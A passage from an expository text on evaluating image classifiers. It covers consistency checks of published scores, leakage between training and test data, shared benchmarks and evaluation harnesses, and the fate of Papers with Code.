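The method that needs less computation works best if researchers vary everything else between runs, including the division into training and test images. In experiments, this division caused more variation than the initial weights did. Averaging 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was no more reliable than averaging about two ideal measurements. If a dataset has several images per patient, each new division must still keep a patient's images together.

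Researchers can also measure the variation once and use it to set a threshold for later experiments. *Nanopath* (2026), which studies networks pretrained for pathology, trained two versions three times each and found a pooled standard deviation of 0.0017 in the final score. It counts only gains above 0.004 as reliable. That threshold is slightly low for comparing two single runs, because their difference would exceed it by chance about 9% of the time.

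Estimating the uncertainty from the test set doesn't require retraining the model. A confidence interval, a McNemar test or a bootstrap over patients needs only saved predictions and takes minutes, even for a model that its developers can train only once.

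## Checking and converting published scores

Few papers publish per-image predictions, but many print enough scores for a reader to rebuild the confusion matrix. The reader can then calculate metrics the paper left out and check whether the printed scores are consistent.

### From printed scores back to counts

A two-class confusion matrix has four counts. If a paper states the number of positive and negative test images, only two of the counts are unknown, and two different scores are usually enough to find them. Recall and specificity are the easiest pair to use:

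- true positives = recall × number of positives
- true negatives = specificity × number of negatives

Kovács and Fazekas (2023) use a suitable example in *mlscorecheck*, which describes their software for testing published scores. A test set has 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and a classifier has a recall of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.85. It therefore found 81 positives and missed 19, and it labelled 850 negatives correctly and 150 wrongly. The other scores follow from these counts:

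| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 931/1,100 | 0.846 |
| Precision | 81/231 | 0.351 |
| F1, positive class | 162/331 | 0.489 |
| F1, negative class | 1,700/1,869 | 0.910 |
| Averaged F1 | (0.489 + 0.910) / 2 | 0.700 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.81 + 0.85) / 2 | 0.830 |

If another paper reports only an F1 of 0.52 on the same 1,100 images, the reader can now compare it with 0.489.

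Rounding limits the accuracy of the conversion. A recall of 0.81 on 100 positive images corresponds to exactly 81 hits, but a specificity of 0.85 on 1,000 negative images corresponds to anywhere from 845 to 855 correct negatives, so F1 could be anywhere from 0.482 to 0.497. A second model with an F1 of 0.49 could therefore not be ranked above or below the first. Recall and specificity reported to four decimal places would give the exact counts.

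Other pairs of scores work too. With accuracy and F1, the number of errors is *E* = (1 − accuracy) × number of images, and the number of true positives is F1 × *E* / (2 × (1 − F1)). With an accuracy of 0.8464 and an F1 of 0.4894, *E* is 169 and the formula gives 81 again. Some pairs do not determine the matrix. For example, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same number on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

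A paper that omits the class sizes may still reveal the share of positives if it prints accuracy, recall and specificity:

share of positives = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

The example gives (0.85 − 0.8464) / (0.85 − 0.81) = 0.09, and the true share is 0.091. The estimate becomes unreliable when recall and specificity are nearly equal, because rounding errors are then large relative to the difference between them.

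With three or more classes, multiplying a class's recall by its size gives the number of correct predictions for that class, and dividing that number by the class's precision gives the number of images the classifier assigned to it. These totals are enough to calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy and every version of F1 discussed earlier, but they usually don't show which classes the classifier confused with each other.

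Reviewers use such conversions to compare studies that report different metrics. *Machine Learning and Glioblastoma* (2021) reviews programs that monitor how glioblastoma, a brain tumour, responds to treatment. The reviewers built a two-by-two table for each separate test set, counting patients, and used it to calculate recall, specificity, precision, F1 and balanced accuracy. Where a study's raw data did not match its published measures, they flagged the mismatch and calculated from the published measures. They copied the AUROC values as published.

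### Two quick checks

With two classes, accuracy is a weighted mean of recall and specificity, so it must lie between them. A paper that reports a recall of 0.88, a specificity of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.93 on the same test set contains an error or uses one of these terms in an unusual sense. With more classes, accuracy must lie between the lowest and highest per-class recall.

The rule can fail for averages over folds if the class proportions differ between folds. Suppose one fold has 90 positives and 10 negatives, and a classifier calls everything positive. Its recall is 1, its specificity 0 and its accuracy 0.9. The next fold has 10 positives and 90 negatives, and the classifier calls everything negative, so recall is 0, specificity is 1 and accuracy is again 0.9. Averaged over the two folds, recall and specificity are both 0.5, but accuracy is 0.9. Real folds rarely differ this much,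 but the check is conclusive only for a single test set, for counts pooled over folds, or for folds with the same mix of classes.

When a test set is small, readers can also check whether a reported accuracy is possible. The number of correct answers is a whole number, so accuracy on 100 images is always a whole percentage. A reported 93.4% would have to be an average over several runs or a score on a different number of images.

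### Searching all possible confusion matrices

Fazekas and Kovács turn this kind of reasoning into a general test. It answers whether any confusion matrix could have produced all the printed scores at once. The test needs the number of positives, the number of negatives and the scores, and it has four steps:

1. Replace each printed score with the interval of values it could stand for. A score of 0.945, rounded to the nearest digit, stands for anything from 0.9445 to 0.9455. If the researchers may have cut off the remaining digits or rounded up, the interval is 0.944 to 0.946.
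2. List every possible number of true positives, from 0 to the number of positives, with every possible number of true negatives.
3. Calculate the scores for each pair and keep the pairs for which every score falls inside its interval.
4. If no pair is left, the printed scores cannot come from the experiment as described.

In one of their examples, a test set has 40 positives and 70 negatives, which allows 2,911 pairs of true-positive and true-negative counts, and the reported accuracy is 0.927. With the wider interval, the classifier must have labeled 102 of the 110 images correctly. If it had 30 true positives, it would need 72 true negatives, but there are only 70 negatives, so the test rejects 30. The table adds two invented scores to show how quickly the number of possible pairs shrinks.

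| Printed scores | Pairs that fit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.927 | 9 (from 32 to 40 true positives) |
| Accuracy 0.927, recall 0.925 | 1 (37 true positives, 65 true negatives) |
| Accuracy 0.927, recall 0.925, specificity 0.900 | none |

Trying every pair is slow for large test sets. Fazekas and Kovács therefore rearrange the formula for each score to calculate the range of true negatives that would fit a given number of true positives. The program then only needs to check the possible counts for the smaller class, which is feasible even with millions of test items. The test covers 20 scores, including F1, precision and the Matthews correlation coefficient.

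A larger example in their paper unintentionally shows how sensitive the test is. The test set has 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives, and the printed scores are an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are right) of 0.9401. Fazekas and Kovács report that two of the roughly six million possible pairs of true-positive and true-negative counts fit these scores: 743 true positives with either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. But those counts give an accuracy of about 0.682. Exactly those two pairs fit an accuracy of 0.6821 and none fits 0.6801, so the paper probably has a misprinted digit.

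Many more confusion matrices fit scores reported to only two decimals. An example in the documentation of mlscorecheck, the Python package that contains the tests, has 530 positives, 902 negatives and five scores, including an accuracy of 0.62 and a recall of 0.22. About 130 confusion matrices fit all five scores. The test still rejects a large error, such as an accuracy of 0.92 instead of 0.62, but it could miss a small one.

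The package has 17 test functions for different kinds of experiment, ten of them for two-class problems and six for problems with more classes. It also has the class sizes of ten public medical datasets built in, including two of skin lesions and seven of retinal images, so a reader checking a paper on one of these only needs to enter the scores.

### When the scores are averages over folds

If researchers pooled the counts of all folds before computing a metric (the score of means), the test works as before on the total numbers of positives and negatives. If they averaged the folds' scores instead (the mean of scores), the numbers of true positives and true negatives are unknown for each fold. Five folds with ten positives and ten negatives each allow more than ten billion combinations of these numbers.

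For accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy, there is a shortcut. Each of these rises in proportion to the counts, so each printed average becomes a pair of linear inequalities. For recall *r* over *k* folds, with rounding error ε, they are

*r* − ε ≤ (TP₁/*p*₁ + … + TPₖ/*p*ₖ) / *k* ≤ *r* + ε

where TPᵢ is the number of true positives in fold *i* and *p*ᵢ the number of positives. Integer linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, either finds whole numbers that satisfy all the inequalities or proves that none exist. F1 and precision have predictions in the denominator, which makes their inequalities nonlinear, so the test cannot use averages of them.

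The reader also needs to know how many positives each fold had. Stratified folds, which spread the classes evenly, allow only one distribution of positives. Without stratification, the program has to try every possible distribution, and the scores fail the test only if they fail under every one. If a paper does not say how it averaged, the reader can run the test under both assumptions.

Fazekas and Kovács applied this version to research on predicting premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, and found a mistake that can happen with any kind of data, including images. The public dataset has 38 positive and 262 negative recordings. A group that included Kovács had already rebuilt the methods of 11 papers that reported near-perfect results, and concluded that the papers had probably added synthetic positive recordings before dividing the data into folds. Adding them first leaks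 test data into training, because the synthetic recordings closely resemble the real ones.

One of the 11 papers reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 in five-fold cross-validation. Fazekas and Kovács tested all 918 ways of distributing the 38 positives over the folds, and none could produce these scores. The paper mentions raising the number of positives to 244, and with that number the scores are possible. The formula for the share of positives gives (0.9733 − 0.9447) / (0.9733 − 0.9139) = 48%, which matches a dataset with 244 positives and 262 negatives. The real dataset has 13% positives.

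In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Fazekas and Kovács also simulated 1,000 experiments with synthetic positives in the test folds and checked the resulting scores against the original dataset. The test detected this mistake in 71% of the experiments when scores were reported to four decimal places, and in fewer when scores were rounded more. A paper that passes the test may therefore still contain this mistake.

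### Retinal vessels and the pixels around them

Kovács and Fazekas first used such tests on a segmentation problem, where the scores are based on counts of pixels instead of images. *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021) examines programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Most papers in this field use the DRIVE dataset, which has an official split of 20 training and 20 test images, so their scores ought to be comparable.

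Each photograph shows the retina as a disc, the field of view, inside a dark rectangular frame. The frame makes up about 30% of the pixels, and any program can tell that it contains no vessels. Some researchers count only the pixels in the disc and others count all of them, usually without saying so. Suppose that, of every 1,000 pixels, 300 lie in the frame, 100 belong to vessels and 600 to the rest of the disc, and a program marks nothing in the frame:

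| Pixels counted | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Share of positives implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc only | 80/100 = 0.800 | 570/600 = 0.950 | 650/700 = 0.929 | 14% |
| Whole image | 80/100 = 0.800 | 870/900 = 0.967 | 950/1,000 = 0.950 | 10% |

Counting the frame raises the same program's accuracy by two points. It also changes the share of positives, so the consistency test can distinguish the two ways of counting from the scores alone. Kovács and Fazekas tested the scores in the 100 most cited papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores fitted neither. The rest fitted only one, and those that included the frame were higher.

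Papers in the field had ranked methods without accounting for this difference. Fazekas and Kovács write in one place that it affected the rankings in most of the papers and in another that it affected all 100. Either way, an official test set was not enough to make the scores comparable. These scores could be corrected, however. Subtracting the 300 frame pixels from the true negatives in the example brings the score from 0.950 back to 0.929, and Kovács and Fazekas used a correction of this kind to produce a new ranking.

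### Ten papers on skin lesions

For image classification, Fazekas and Kovács checked the ten most cited papers from a 2021 survey, all on recognising skin cancer and other skin lesions in photographs. Three were unsuitable, for example because they did not describe their test images in enough detail. The other seven contained 139 sets of scores, since most papers report scores for several versions of their method.

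The most serious problems were in Harangi (2018), whose method combines several neural networks, and Al-masni et al. (2020), whose method outlines each lesion before classifying it.

| Papers | Sets of scores | Sets that fit no confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers without contradictions | 34 | 0 |
| Three papers with a few, possibly typing errors | 77 | 6 |
| Al-masni and colleagues | 8 | 4 |
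| Harangi | 20 | 20 |

Fazekas and Kovács tried to make sense of Harangi's scores. They assumed first that the accuracy for melanoma left out one of the two other classes, and then that the paper had swapped accuracy and specificity. Neither assumption fitted the stated number of test images, and the cause of the mismatch remains unknown. They concluded that the scores are not comparable with those of other papers on the same dataset.

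The contradictions in the paper by Al-masni and colleagues have an explanation. They computed recall twice, once with each class as the positive one, and averaged the two values with the class sizes as weights. With *p* positives and *n* negatives, this gives

(*p* · TP/*p* + *n* · TN/*n*) / (*p* + *n*) = (TP + TN) / (*p* + *n*)

which is accuracy. In the example with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, a paper that followed this method would report a "recall" of 0.846 and a "specificity" of 0.814, although the classifier finds 81% of the positives and clears 85% of the negatives. The arithmetic is correct and the paper mentions the weighting, but a reader who copies the recall into a comparison table would be copying an accuracy. Fazekas and Kovács found that later papers do cite scores from these influential papers to compare and rank methods.

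### The accuracy of the duodenal network

The same check works on the study of duodenal biopsies by Kowsari and colleagues, whose comparison table gives their network an accuracy of 93.39%. They reported the recall for each class to two decimals in both tests. The test set had 22,196 celiac, 22,194 healthy and 22,198 EE patches. Because the classes are almost equal in size, accuracy nearly equals the unweighted mean of the three recalls.

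| Colour settings in the test | Recall, celiac | Recall, healthy | Recall, EE | Accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 93.5% to 94.3% |
| Partly new | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 90.8% to 91.7% |

The lower limit in the first row assumes that each recall was as low as rounding allows: (0.985 + 0.825 + 0.995) / 3 = 0.935. The upper limit is (0.995 + 0.835 + 1.000) / 3 = 0.943. The printed 93.39% lies just below this range and far above the range in the second row, so it almost certainly belongs to the test with the training colours. However, the recalls imply at least 62,263 correct patches out of 66,588, while 93.39% corresponds to about 62,187. The F1 of 0.91 for healthy tissue is possible only if recall for that class was at least 0.83, which raises the lower limit to 93.7% and widens the gap slightly.

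The reason for the contradiction is unknown and may be harmless. The accuracy could come from another training run or contain a typing error. If the researchers rounded the recalls up instead of to the nearest digit, the lower limit drops to 93.0% and the contradiction disappears. A few tenths of a point also do not change the network's rank in the table, because the next method has 90.59%. It matters far more whether patches from the same child were in both the training and test sets, which the check cannot detect.

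### Errors that arithmetic cannot find or undo

A contradiction proves that either the scores or the reader's assumptions about the experiment are wrong, but not which. The assumptions are easy to get wrong. Vangala and colleagues removed identical files from a collection of chest radiographs and tested on 618 images, so a reader who assumed the official 624 could find a contradiction in correct scores. A mean over three training runs can look impossible if the reader treats it as the result of a single run. It is sensible to try other plausible assumptions, as Fazekas and Kovács did, before accusing a paper of an error.

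Scores that pass these tests are not necessarily right. The mlscorecheck documentation warns that the tests cannot guarantee that researchers used the protocol they describe. Any scores computed from one real confusion matrix are consistent, however the researchers obtained the matrix. The inflated scores from the random split in Li and Oluwadare's brain MRI study also come from real counts, and converting them to F1 would not remove the effect of the leakage. The test found the synthetic recordings in the birth data only because they changed the number of test items, and most leaky splits do not change that number.

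Conversion also cannot correct for differences between test images. Readers can calculate two papers' scores with the same formula and, if they have recall and specificity, adjust both to the same prevalence. They could correct the retinal scores because the extra pixels in some papers were all easy negatives, whose effect they could subtract. When two papers test on different patients or photographs, readers cannot subtract the effect of that difference.

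## Shared benchmarks and common evaluation software

Researchers can agree on the evaluation protocol before anyone runs a test, so that readers don't have to convert scores afterwards. What they share can range from a folder of images to an evaluation harness, a versioned program that loads a model, runs a fixed protocol and returns the score. The table adds one shared element at a time.

| Shared element | Disagreement it removes | What can still differ |
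|---|---|---|
| Dataset | images, classes, labels and prevalence | the split and every later choice |
| Fixed split | training and test images, and leakage if the split is sound | tuning on the test images, image preparation, metric |
| Hidden test set with limited submissions | tuning on the test images, and the metric, because the organisers compute it | image preparation, amount of tuning, extra training data |
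| Fixed recipe for image preparation and tuning | unequal effort on the new method and its competitors | the programs that carry out the recipe |
| Evaluation harness | formulas, averaging rules and software defaults | random variation between training runs, pretraining data |

A fixed split helps only if it keeps related images together. In *CTSCAN*, Ivchenko (2026) examined a segmentation dataset of 89 chest scans cut into 10,423 slices. The original program divided the slices at random, so all 89 scans appeared in both the training and the test set. Ivchenko trained the same network on that split and on a new one that kept each scan's slices together. Its Dice score, which is F1 counted in pixels, was 0.67 on the old split and 0.21 on the new one. The new test set has only ten scans, so 0.21 is a rough figure, but the gap is too large to be chance. Ivchenko published the lists of slices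 and a results page that ranks models only on the new split.

### Hidden test sets

In a competition with a hidden test set, such as the BACH competition on breast tissue, the organisers withhold the test labels. Competitors upload their predictions, and the organisers return a score.

Organisers also have to limit the number of submissions, because every returned score reveals a little about the labels. Suppose a competitor uploads 500 submissions of random answers to a two-class test set of 1,000 images, without looking at any of them. Each submission scores about 50%, give or take 1.6 points. The competitor then reverses every answer in the submissions that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 500 for each image. The vote would be right on about 71% of the images. The same method would reach about 53% with only ten submissions, and about 57% with 500 submissions on a test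 set of 10,000 images.

Honest competitors do something similar, to a much smaller degree, when they keep the changes that raised their score and drop the others. Limiting submissions and using a large test set both reduce the effect.

A hidden test set does not control how teams train their systems. One team may use additional images or a better pretrained network, and the ranking will not show how much of its lead came from those advantages. If the organisers publish the test images without labels, a team could also label them by hand. Some organisers may therefore prefer to collect programs instead of predictions and run the programs on images that nobody else has seen.

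### An audit of satellite-image models

Research on satellite images has many public datasets, but its scores still disagree. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, reviewed 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. The papers present large networks pretrained on satellite images for other researchers to adapt to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. Two language models extracted the results, and one of the researchers checked the cases where separate extractions disagreed.

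The 152 papers used 401 different benchmarks, with an average of 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. The three most popular, EuroSAT, NWPU-RESISC45 and AID, are all classification datasets and together account for 10.6% of the evaluations. Of the 143 papers that Corley and colleagues could check, 50 used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks used in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Part of that rise may reflect a larger number of papers, but a separate measure of how concentrated the evaluations are has also not improved since 2023.

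They then found 252 combinations of model, benchmark, metric and type of protocol (such as fine-tuning or training only the last layer) for which at least two papers reported a score. The median gap between the highest and lowest reported scores was 0.1 points, but the gap was at least 5 points for 47 combinations, at least 10 for 18, and more than 20 for 6. Scores from repeated training runs of a classifier under one fixed protocol typically differ by about one point.

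Ten combinations had the largest gaps, and four of those are classification results:

| Model | Dataset | Protocol | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | What the papers leave unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | UCMerced | no training | 43.5% | 88.8% | prompts, model version, scoring, choice of images |
| CaCo | NWPU-RESISC45 | fine-tuning | 68.6% | 88.3% | how one paper trained the last layer |
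| Scale-MAE | NWPU-RESISC45 | fine-tuning | 78.0% | 95.7% | whether one paper froze the pretrained weights |
| GPT-4o | AID | no training | 58.3% | 74.7% | prompts, model version, choice of images, how answers became classes |

The other six come from tasks in which a model labels pixels. One paper reports 30.1 for the model CROMA on a map of cashew plantations, and another reports 62.2. The score is intersection over union, averaged over classes. The papers don't describe their decoders (the network parts that turn CROMA's output into a map) well enough to tell whether they match.

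In all these cases the dataset was the same. Two teams can both report "fine-tuning" on EuroSAT and still resize the images differently, train for different lengths of time, or update different parts of the network.

The median gap of only 0.1 points may partly reflect how often papers copy scores from each other, because copied scores match even if nobody could reproduce them. Seven papers report a score for Scale-MAE on NWPU-RESISC45, but Corley and colleagues warn that a score repeated across papers does not show that each team ran the experiment.

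Some of the large gaps could also be errors in the audit. Five people checked the extracted data for 37 papers and agreed with 89.3% of it, but they agreed with each other least often on the sampled results. They mostly disagreed about the type of protocol or the share of the training data used. The audit groups results by those labels, so a gap might come from the extraction wrongly grouping two protocols together. But if trained readers cannot agree on which protocol a paper used, someone who copies its score into a table probably can't tell either.

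### From a folder of images to a harness

Corley and colleagues call most existing collections "dataset bundles". GEO-Bench, for example, provides satellite datasets with fixed splits and a toolkit, and PANGAEA provides a common code base for a fixed list of tasks. A researcher typically takes a copy and writes or adapts the training program, so the learning rate, image cropping and rule for averaging over classes can differ from one copy to the next.

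With a harness, everyone runs the same program:

1. The researcher enters the name of a model and the name and version of a task.
2. The harness loads the model's weights and prepares the images as the task definition prescribes.
3. If the task involves training, such as fitting a new last layer, the harness uses the prescribed settings or searches for good ones within a prescribed budget.
4. The harness computes the metric with its own code and stores the score with the version numbers.

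Evaluation software needs version numbers because even good protocols need corrections. If the maintainers change how the software crops images, scores from the old and new versions are no longer comparable, and readers can see this from the version number. *lm-evaluation-harness* already uses version numbers this way for language models. For images, the nearest equivalent that Corley and colleagues name is VTAB, a set of 19 tasks with reference programs for adapting a pretrained network to each.

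Papers should compute scores with common code because different programs can score the same trained model differently. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, trained a network to draw boxes around signs of disease in photographs of vines, then computed mAP50 for the same weights with two programs. This metric is the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over classes, where a predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a labelled box is at least 0.5. The evaluator built into the Ultralytics software returned 0.845, and pycocotools, the official program of the COCO detection benchmark, returned 0.836.

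The gap of 0.009 is large compared with the differences between the five networks in Wang's study, which score between 0.836 and 0.851 with pycocotools. RT-DETR, at 0.843, ranks above the network at 0.836, but a paper that took only the lower-scoring network's result from Ultralytics would reverse their order. Neither order is reliable, because five training runs of one network had a standard deviation of 0.007, and a table of single scores would not show this variation either. Wang does not explain why the evaluators differ and uses pycocotools for every comparison.

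Corley and colleagues propose a shared core of satellite-image datasets and one evaluation harness maintained by a third party. The harness would have separate tracks for optical images, radar, models that combine images with text or other data, time series, and maps. Researchers would report results only for the tracks their model is meant to handle. They could start with the ten most common benchmarks, or with GEO-Bench and PANGAEA, until developers, benchmark maintainers and the people who use the maps agree on something better. A checklist for reviewers includes the use of at least three datasets from a shared core.

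Some researchers object that satellite data are too varied for a common standard, because sensors differ in resolution and in the wavelengths they record. Corley and colleagues reply that differences between sensors cannot explain the 32-point gap for CROMA, because it arose within a single benchmark. Their reply is convincing for the gaps they found, but it leaves open which datasets belong in the core, which may be the harder problem in a field with this many sensors.

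A harness also needs models it can run. In the audit, 59 of the 152 papers released no weights, so nobody else could have tested those networks. Other papers propose a training method instead of a finished network, and a fair test has to repeat the training, which takes far more computation than calculating a score.

### Zero-shot learning under one protocol

In zero-shot learning, a classifier has to recognise classes from descriptions, such as a list of attributes stating that a zebra has stripes and hooves, without having seen training images of those classes. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, compared 13 methods using the same image features, splits and metric. They first ran the published code for several methods in the original set-ups and mostly reproduced the published scores, so errors in that code do not explain their later findings.

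Most methods classified images from the output of a network pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Xian and colleagues noticed that some "unseen" test classes were among those 1,000, so the network had already learned to recognise them from labelled photographs. In AWA1, a collection of animal photographs, six of the ten test classes overlapped, including the leopard and the hippopotamus. Seven of 12 overlapped in aPY, a small collection of everyday objects and animals, but only one of 50 in the bird collection CUB. All the methods were more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others.

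Xian and colleagues created new data splits in which none of the test classes are among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table shows the accuracy of five of the methods on AWA1 and each one's rank among all 13, calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Old split | Rank | New split | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.6% | 1 | 53.0% | 9 |
| GFZSL | 80.5% | 2 | 68.3% | 1 |
| ALE | 78.6% | 3 | 59.9% | 4 |
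| SJE | 76.7% | 4 | 65.6% | 2 |
| SSE | 68.8% | 9 | 60.1% | 3 |

When they ranked the methods over several datasets, GFZSL stayed in first place, while a method called SYNC fell from second to seventh.

Leakage may not explain the whole 28-point drop for SAE, because the new split also has different test animals and about 18% fewer training images. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the main cause, since CUB lost 20% of its training images and its scores hardly changed. The ten test animals, however, may be harder to recognise.

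SAE's score on AWA1 also shows how several small differences add up:

| Protocol | SAE's accuracy on AWA1 |
|---|---|
| As published | 84.7% |
| Mean of the per-class accuracies instead of the share of all images | 82.0% |
| Image features that every method in the comparison used | 80.6% |
| New split | 53.0% |

On the scene dataset SUN, two methods had reported accuracy on ten test classes, although the standard split has 72. One of them, ESZSL, scored 64.3% on ten classes in the rerun and 57.3% on all 72, though the image features also differed. SYNC's published SUN score came from a network pretrained on another scene dataset that included some of SUN's test classes. A table of the published scores would have listed them all as results on the same dataset.

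A common protocol can also expose a published score that others cannot reproduce. The paper that introduced SSE reported 76.3% on AWA1. Xian and colleagues got 64.9% with the published program and features, and only 73.8% when they tuned the settings on the test images, which should inflate the score.

### Small datasets and a neglected baseline

*Image Classification With Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether methods for learning from few images had improved by rerunning ten methods from papers published between 2017 and 2021. Its benchmark has five datasets of small everyday photographs, birds, skin lesions, satellite images and medieval manuscripts, with roughly 30 to 80 training images per class.

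On each dataset, all the methods used the same training schedule and the same network, apart from changes that a method itself made to the network. For every method and dataset, an automatic search chose the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising) and the method's own settings. The search used only validation images and ran the same number of trials for every method. Brigato and colleagues then trained each method 30 times in total, over three splits where the dataset allowed it, and averaged the balanced accuracy.

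The baseline was ordinary training with cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for classifiers. With the default settings usual for large datasets, it scored 57.74% on average, and all ten specialised methods beat it. After the same search for good settings as the other methods, it scored 70.24%, and only Harmonic Networks, a 2019 method, was clearly better, at 74%. A paper that compared any of the ten with the untuned baseline could therefore have reported progress, but for nine of them most or all of the gain would have come from the weak baseline.

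The original papers had weak baselines. In four comparisons with the same network and source dataset, the baseline of Brigato and colleagues beat the published one by about 3, 9, 19 and 29 points. Three of the proposed methods came within about a point of their published scores when Brigato and colleagues reran them. The original researchers had apparently tuned their own methods well and left the baseline at its defaults. The comparisons are not exact, because papers in this field draw their own random samples from larger datasets.

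Tuning only some of a baseline's hyperparameters may not be enough. Two of the researchers had earlier proposed one of the ten methods, the cosine loss, and compared it with cross-entropy by tuning the learning rate for both but keeping the weight decay fixed. In the new study, they tried all combinations of eight weight decays and a range of learning rates on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The cosine loss was better at six of the eight weight decays, so a comparison at one arbitrary value would usually favour it. Cross-entropy's accuracy rose from about 46% with default settings to about 58% with the best ones, which included a much stronger weight decay than usual.

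Their common recipe also put the cosine loss at a disadvantage. On the small photographs, the search missed good settings for this loss, and its score was about five points lower than in the full grid. The grid figure is somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best settings by their scores on the test images, but a method that is hard to tune will do worse under a recipe with a limited tuning budget. Some would say this is fair, since users have limited budgets too.

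Brigato and colleagues also had to leave out many methods, some because their code had not been released and five others because their code failed to train properly or gave very poor results. A shared benchmark can rank only methods that other people can run, which may not be the best ones.

### Many papers, one test set

When many papers report results on the same test set, a lucky score can rank first, just as it can when one researcher tries many settings on the test images. If 100 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors, the highest score should be about 0.8 points too high on 10,000 test images and 3.4 points too high on 500. Researchers also build on methods that have scored well before, which could make the effect larger. Brigato and colleagues collected 26 papers on small datasets, and half of them used CIFAR-10.

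When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets after about a decade of use, the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. This is the best evidence on large test sets, and it is fairly reassuring. The finding may not hold for medical collections with a few hundred test images, where a score can be several points too high by chance.

Corley and colleagues accept that gains on a fixed core can be specific to it. They recommend that the maintainers release updated versions, and that models also be tested on regions and dates the core does not cover. But scores on the old and new versions are not comparable until someone runs the same models on both.

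### Who chooses the benchmark

A shared benchmark stops researchers from picking the datasets on which their method does best, but the people who assemble the benchmark then choose the datasets for everyone. Corley and colleagues use "benchmark lottery" for cases in which the choice of benchmark matters more than real progress.

In zero-shot learning, the ranking of methods can depend on the dataset. GFZSL ranked first on the datasets with attributes. Xian and colleagues tested ten methods on about 1,500 ImageNet classes closely related to the training classes, using word vectors as class descriptions. There, GFZSL came last with 1.45%, and SYNC came first with 9.26%.

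Scores depended just as much on which classes the classifier could choose from. In ordinary zero-shot tests, it chooses only among the unseen classes. When Xian and colleagues also allowed the training classes as answers, which is closer to real use, GFZSL's accuracy on the unseen SUN classes fell from 60.6% to 0.0%. ALE's fell from 58.1% to 21.8%, but ALE had the best combined result across training and unseen classes on that dataset.

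The ranking of methods also depends on the dataset, on a smaller scale, in the five datasets for small-data methods. On skin lesions, a network pretrained on ImageNet clearly beat the best method trained from scratch, but on medieval manuscripts it scored two points lower. However, Harmonic Networks did best or about as well as the best on all five datasets, so the choice of dataset does not always determine which method ranks first.

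When a benchmark contains several kinds of data and reports results for each separately, readers can see which result applies to their problem. An average over all the datasets is convenient for ranking, but it depends on which datasets the organisers included.

### What an accuracy table leaves out

Tables that rank classifiers by accuracy encourage researchers to improve accuracy at the expense of other qualities. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers, including accuracy, robustness to blurred or distorted images, how well a network's stated confidence matches its success rate, how evenly it performs across classes, and its size.

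The nine qualities do not all improve together. Training on a larger dataset improved most of them. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to deceive it, made networks more robust to such attacks and to unfamiliar image styles, such as sketches, but significantly lowered their accuracy and made their performance less even across classes. A user who expects distorted images could therefore reasonably choose a network that ranks well below the top of an accuracy table.

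This objection applies more to single-column tables than to shared benchmarks in general. Hesse and colleagues combined the nine tests into one benchmark that works on any ImageNet classifier without further training. They also offer a combined score with adjustable weights, though any single ranking depends on those weights. All nine tests are based on ImageNet's classes, so they are little help in predicting how a network would do on radiographs or satellite images.

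Corley and colleagues raise a related concern about satellite datasets, which often cover places where labels were easy to collect. A harness can return the same score every time on a test that has little to do with the maps people need. Any bad choice by the maintainers also affects everyone who uses the harness.

### The end of Papers with Code

Public results tables need someone to maintain them. From 2018, most researchers could look up the best published score for a dataset on Papers with Code, a free website that linked papers to their code and to ranked tables of results. Meta bought it in December 2019 and closed it in July 2025. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the site had 9,327 results tables and closed without notice, and its address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Codesota runs a competing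 site, so it has an interest in making the loss look large.

Volunteers saved copies of the data, which remain available but receive no new entries. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some of the lost information still cannot be fully recovered, including historical results tables and links between papers and independent programs. It concludes that even widely used infrastructure backed by a large company can disappear when the company's priorities change.

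The old tables accepted scores from papers, so two neighbouring rows could come from different splits, image sizes or formulas. Better maintenance would not have fixed this. The tables were a convenient index of published numbers, but they were a valid ranking only where the papers had used the same protocol.

In May 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face launched a new version of Papers with Code. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) reports about 3,000 results after the first week. Programs based on language models read the papers and build the tables, and Rogge wrote on Hacker News that he was checking the results himself for the time being. By November, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) described the new site as the best-known results table in machine learning. The paper uses similar automatic extraction for networks that process graphs, and its program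 found recent results missing from an established, manually updated table. Automatic extraction can keep a table current, but the scores still come from papers with different protocols.

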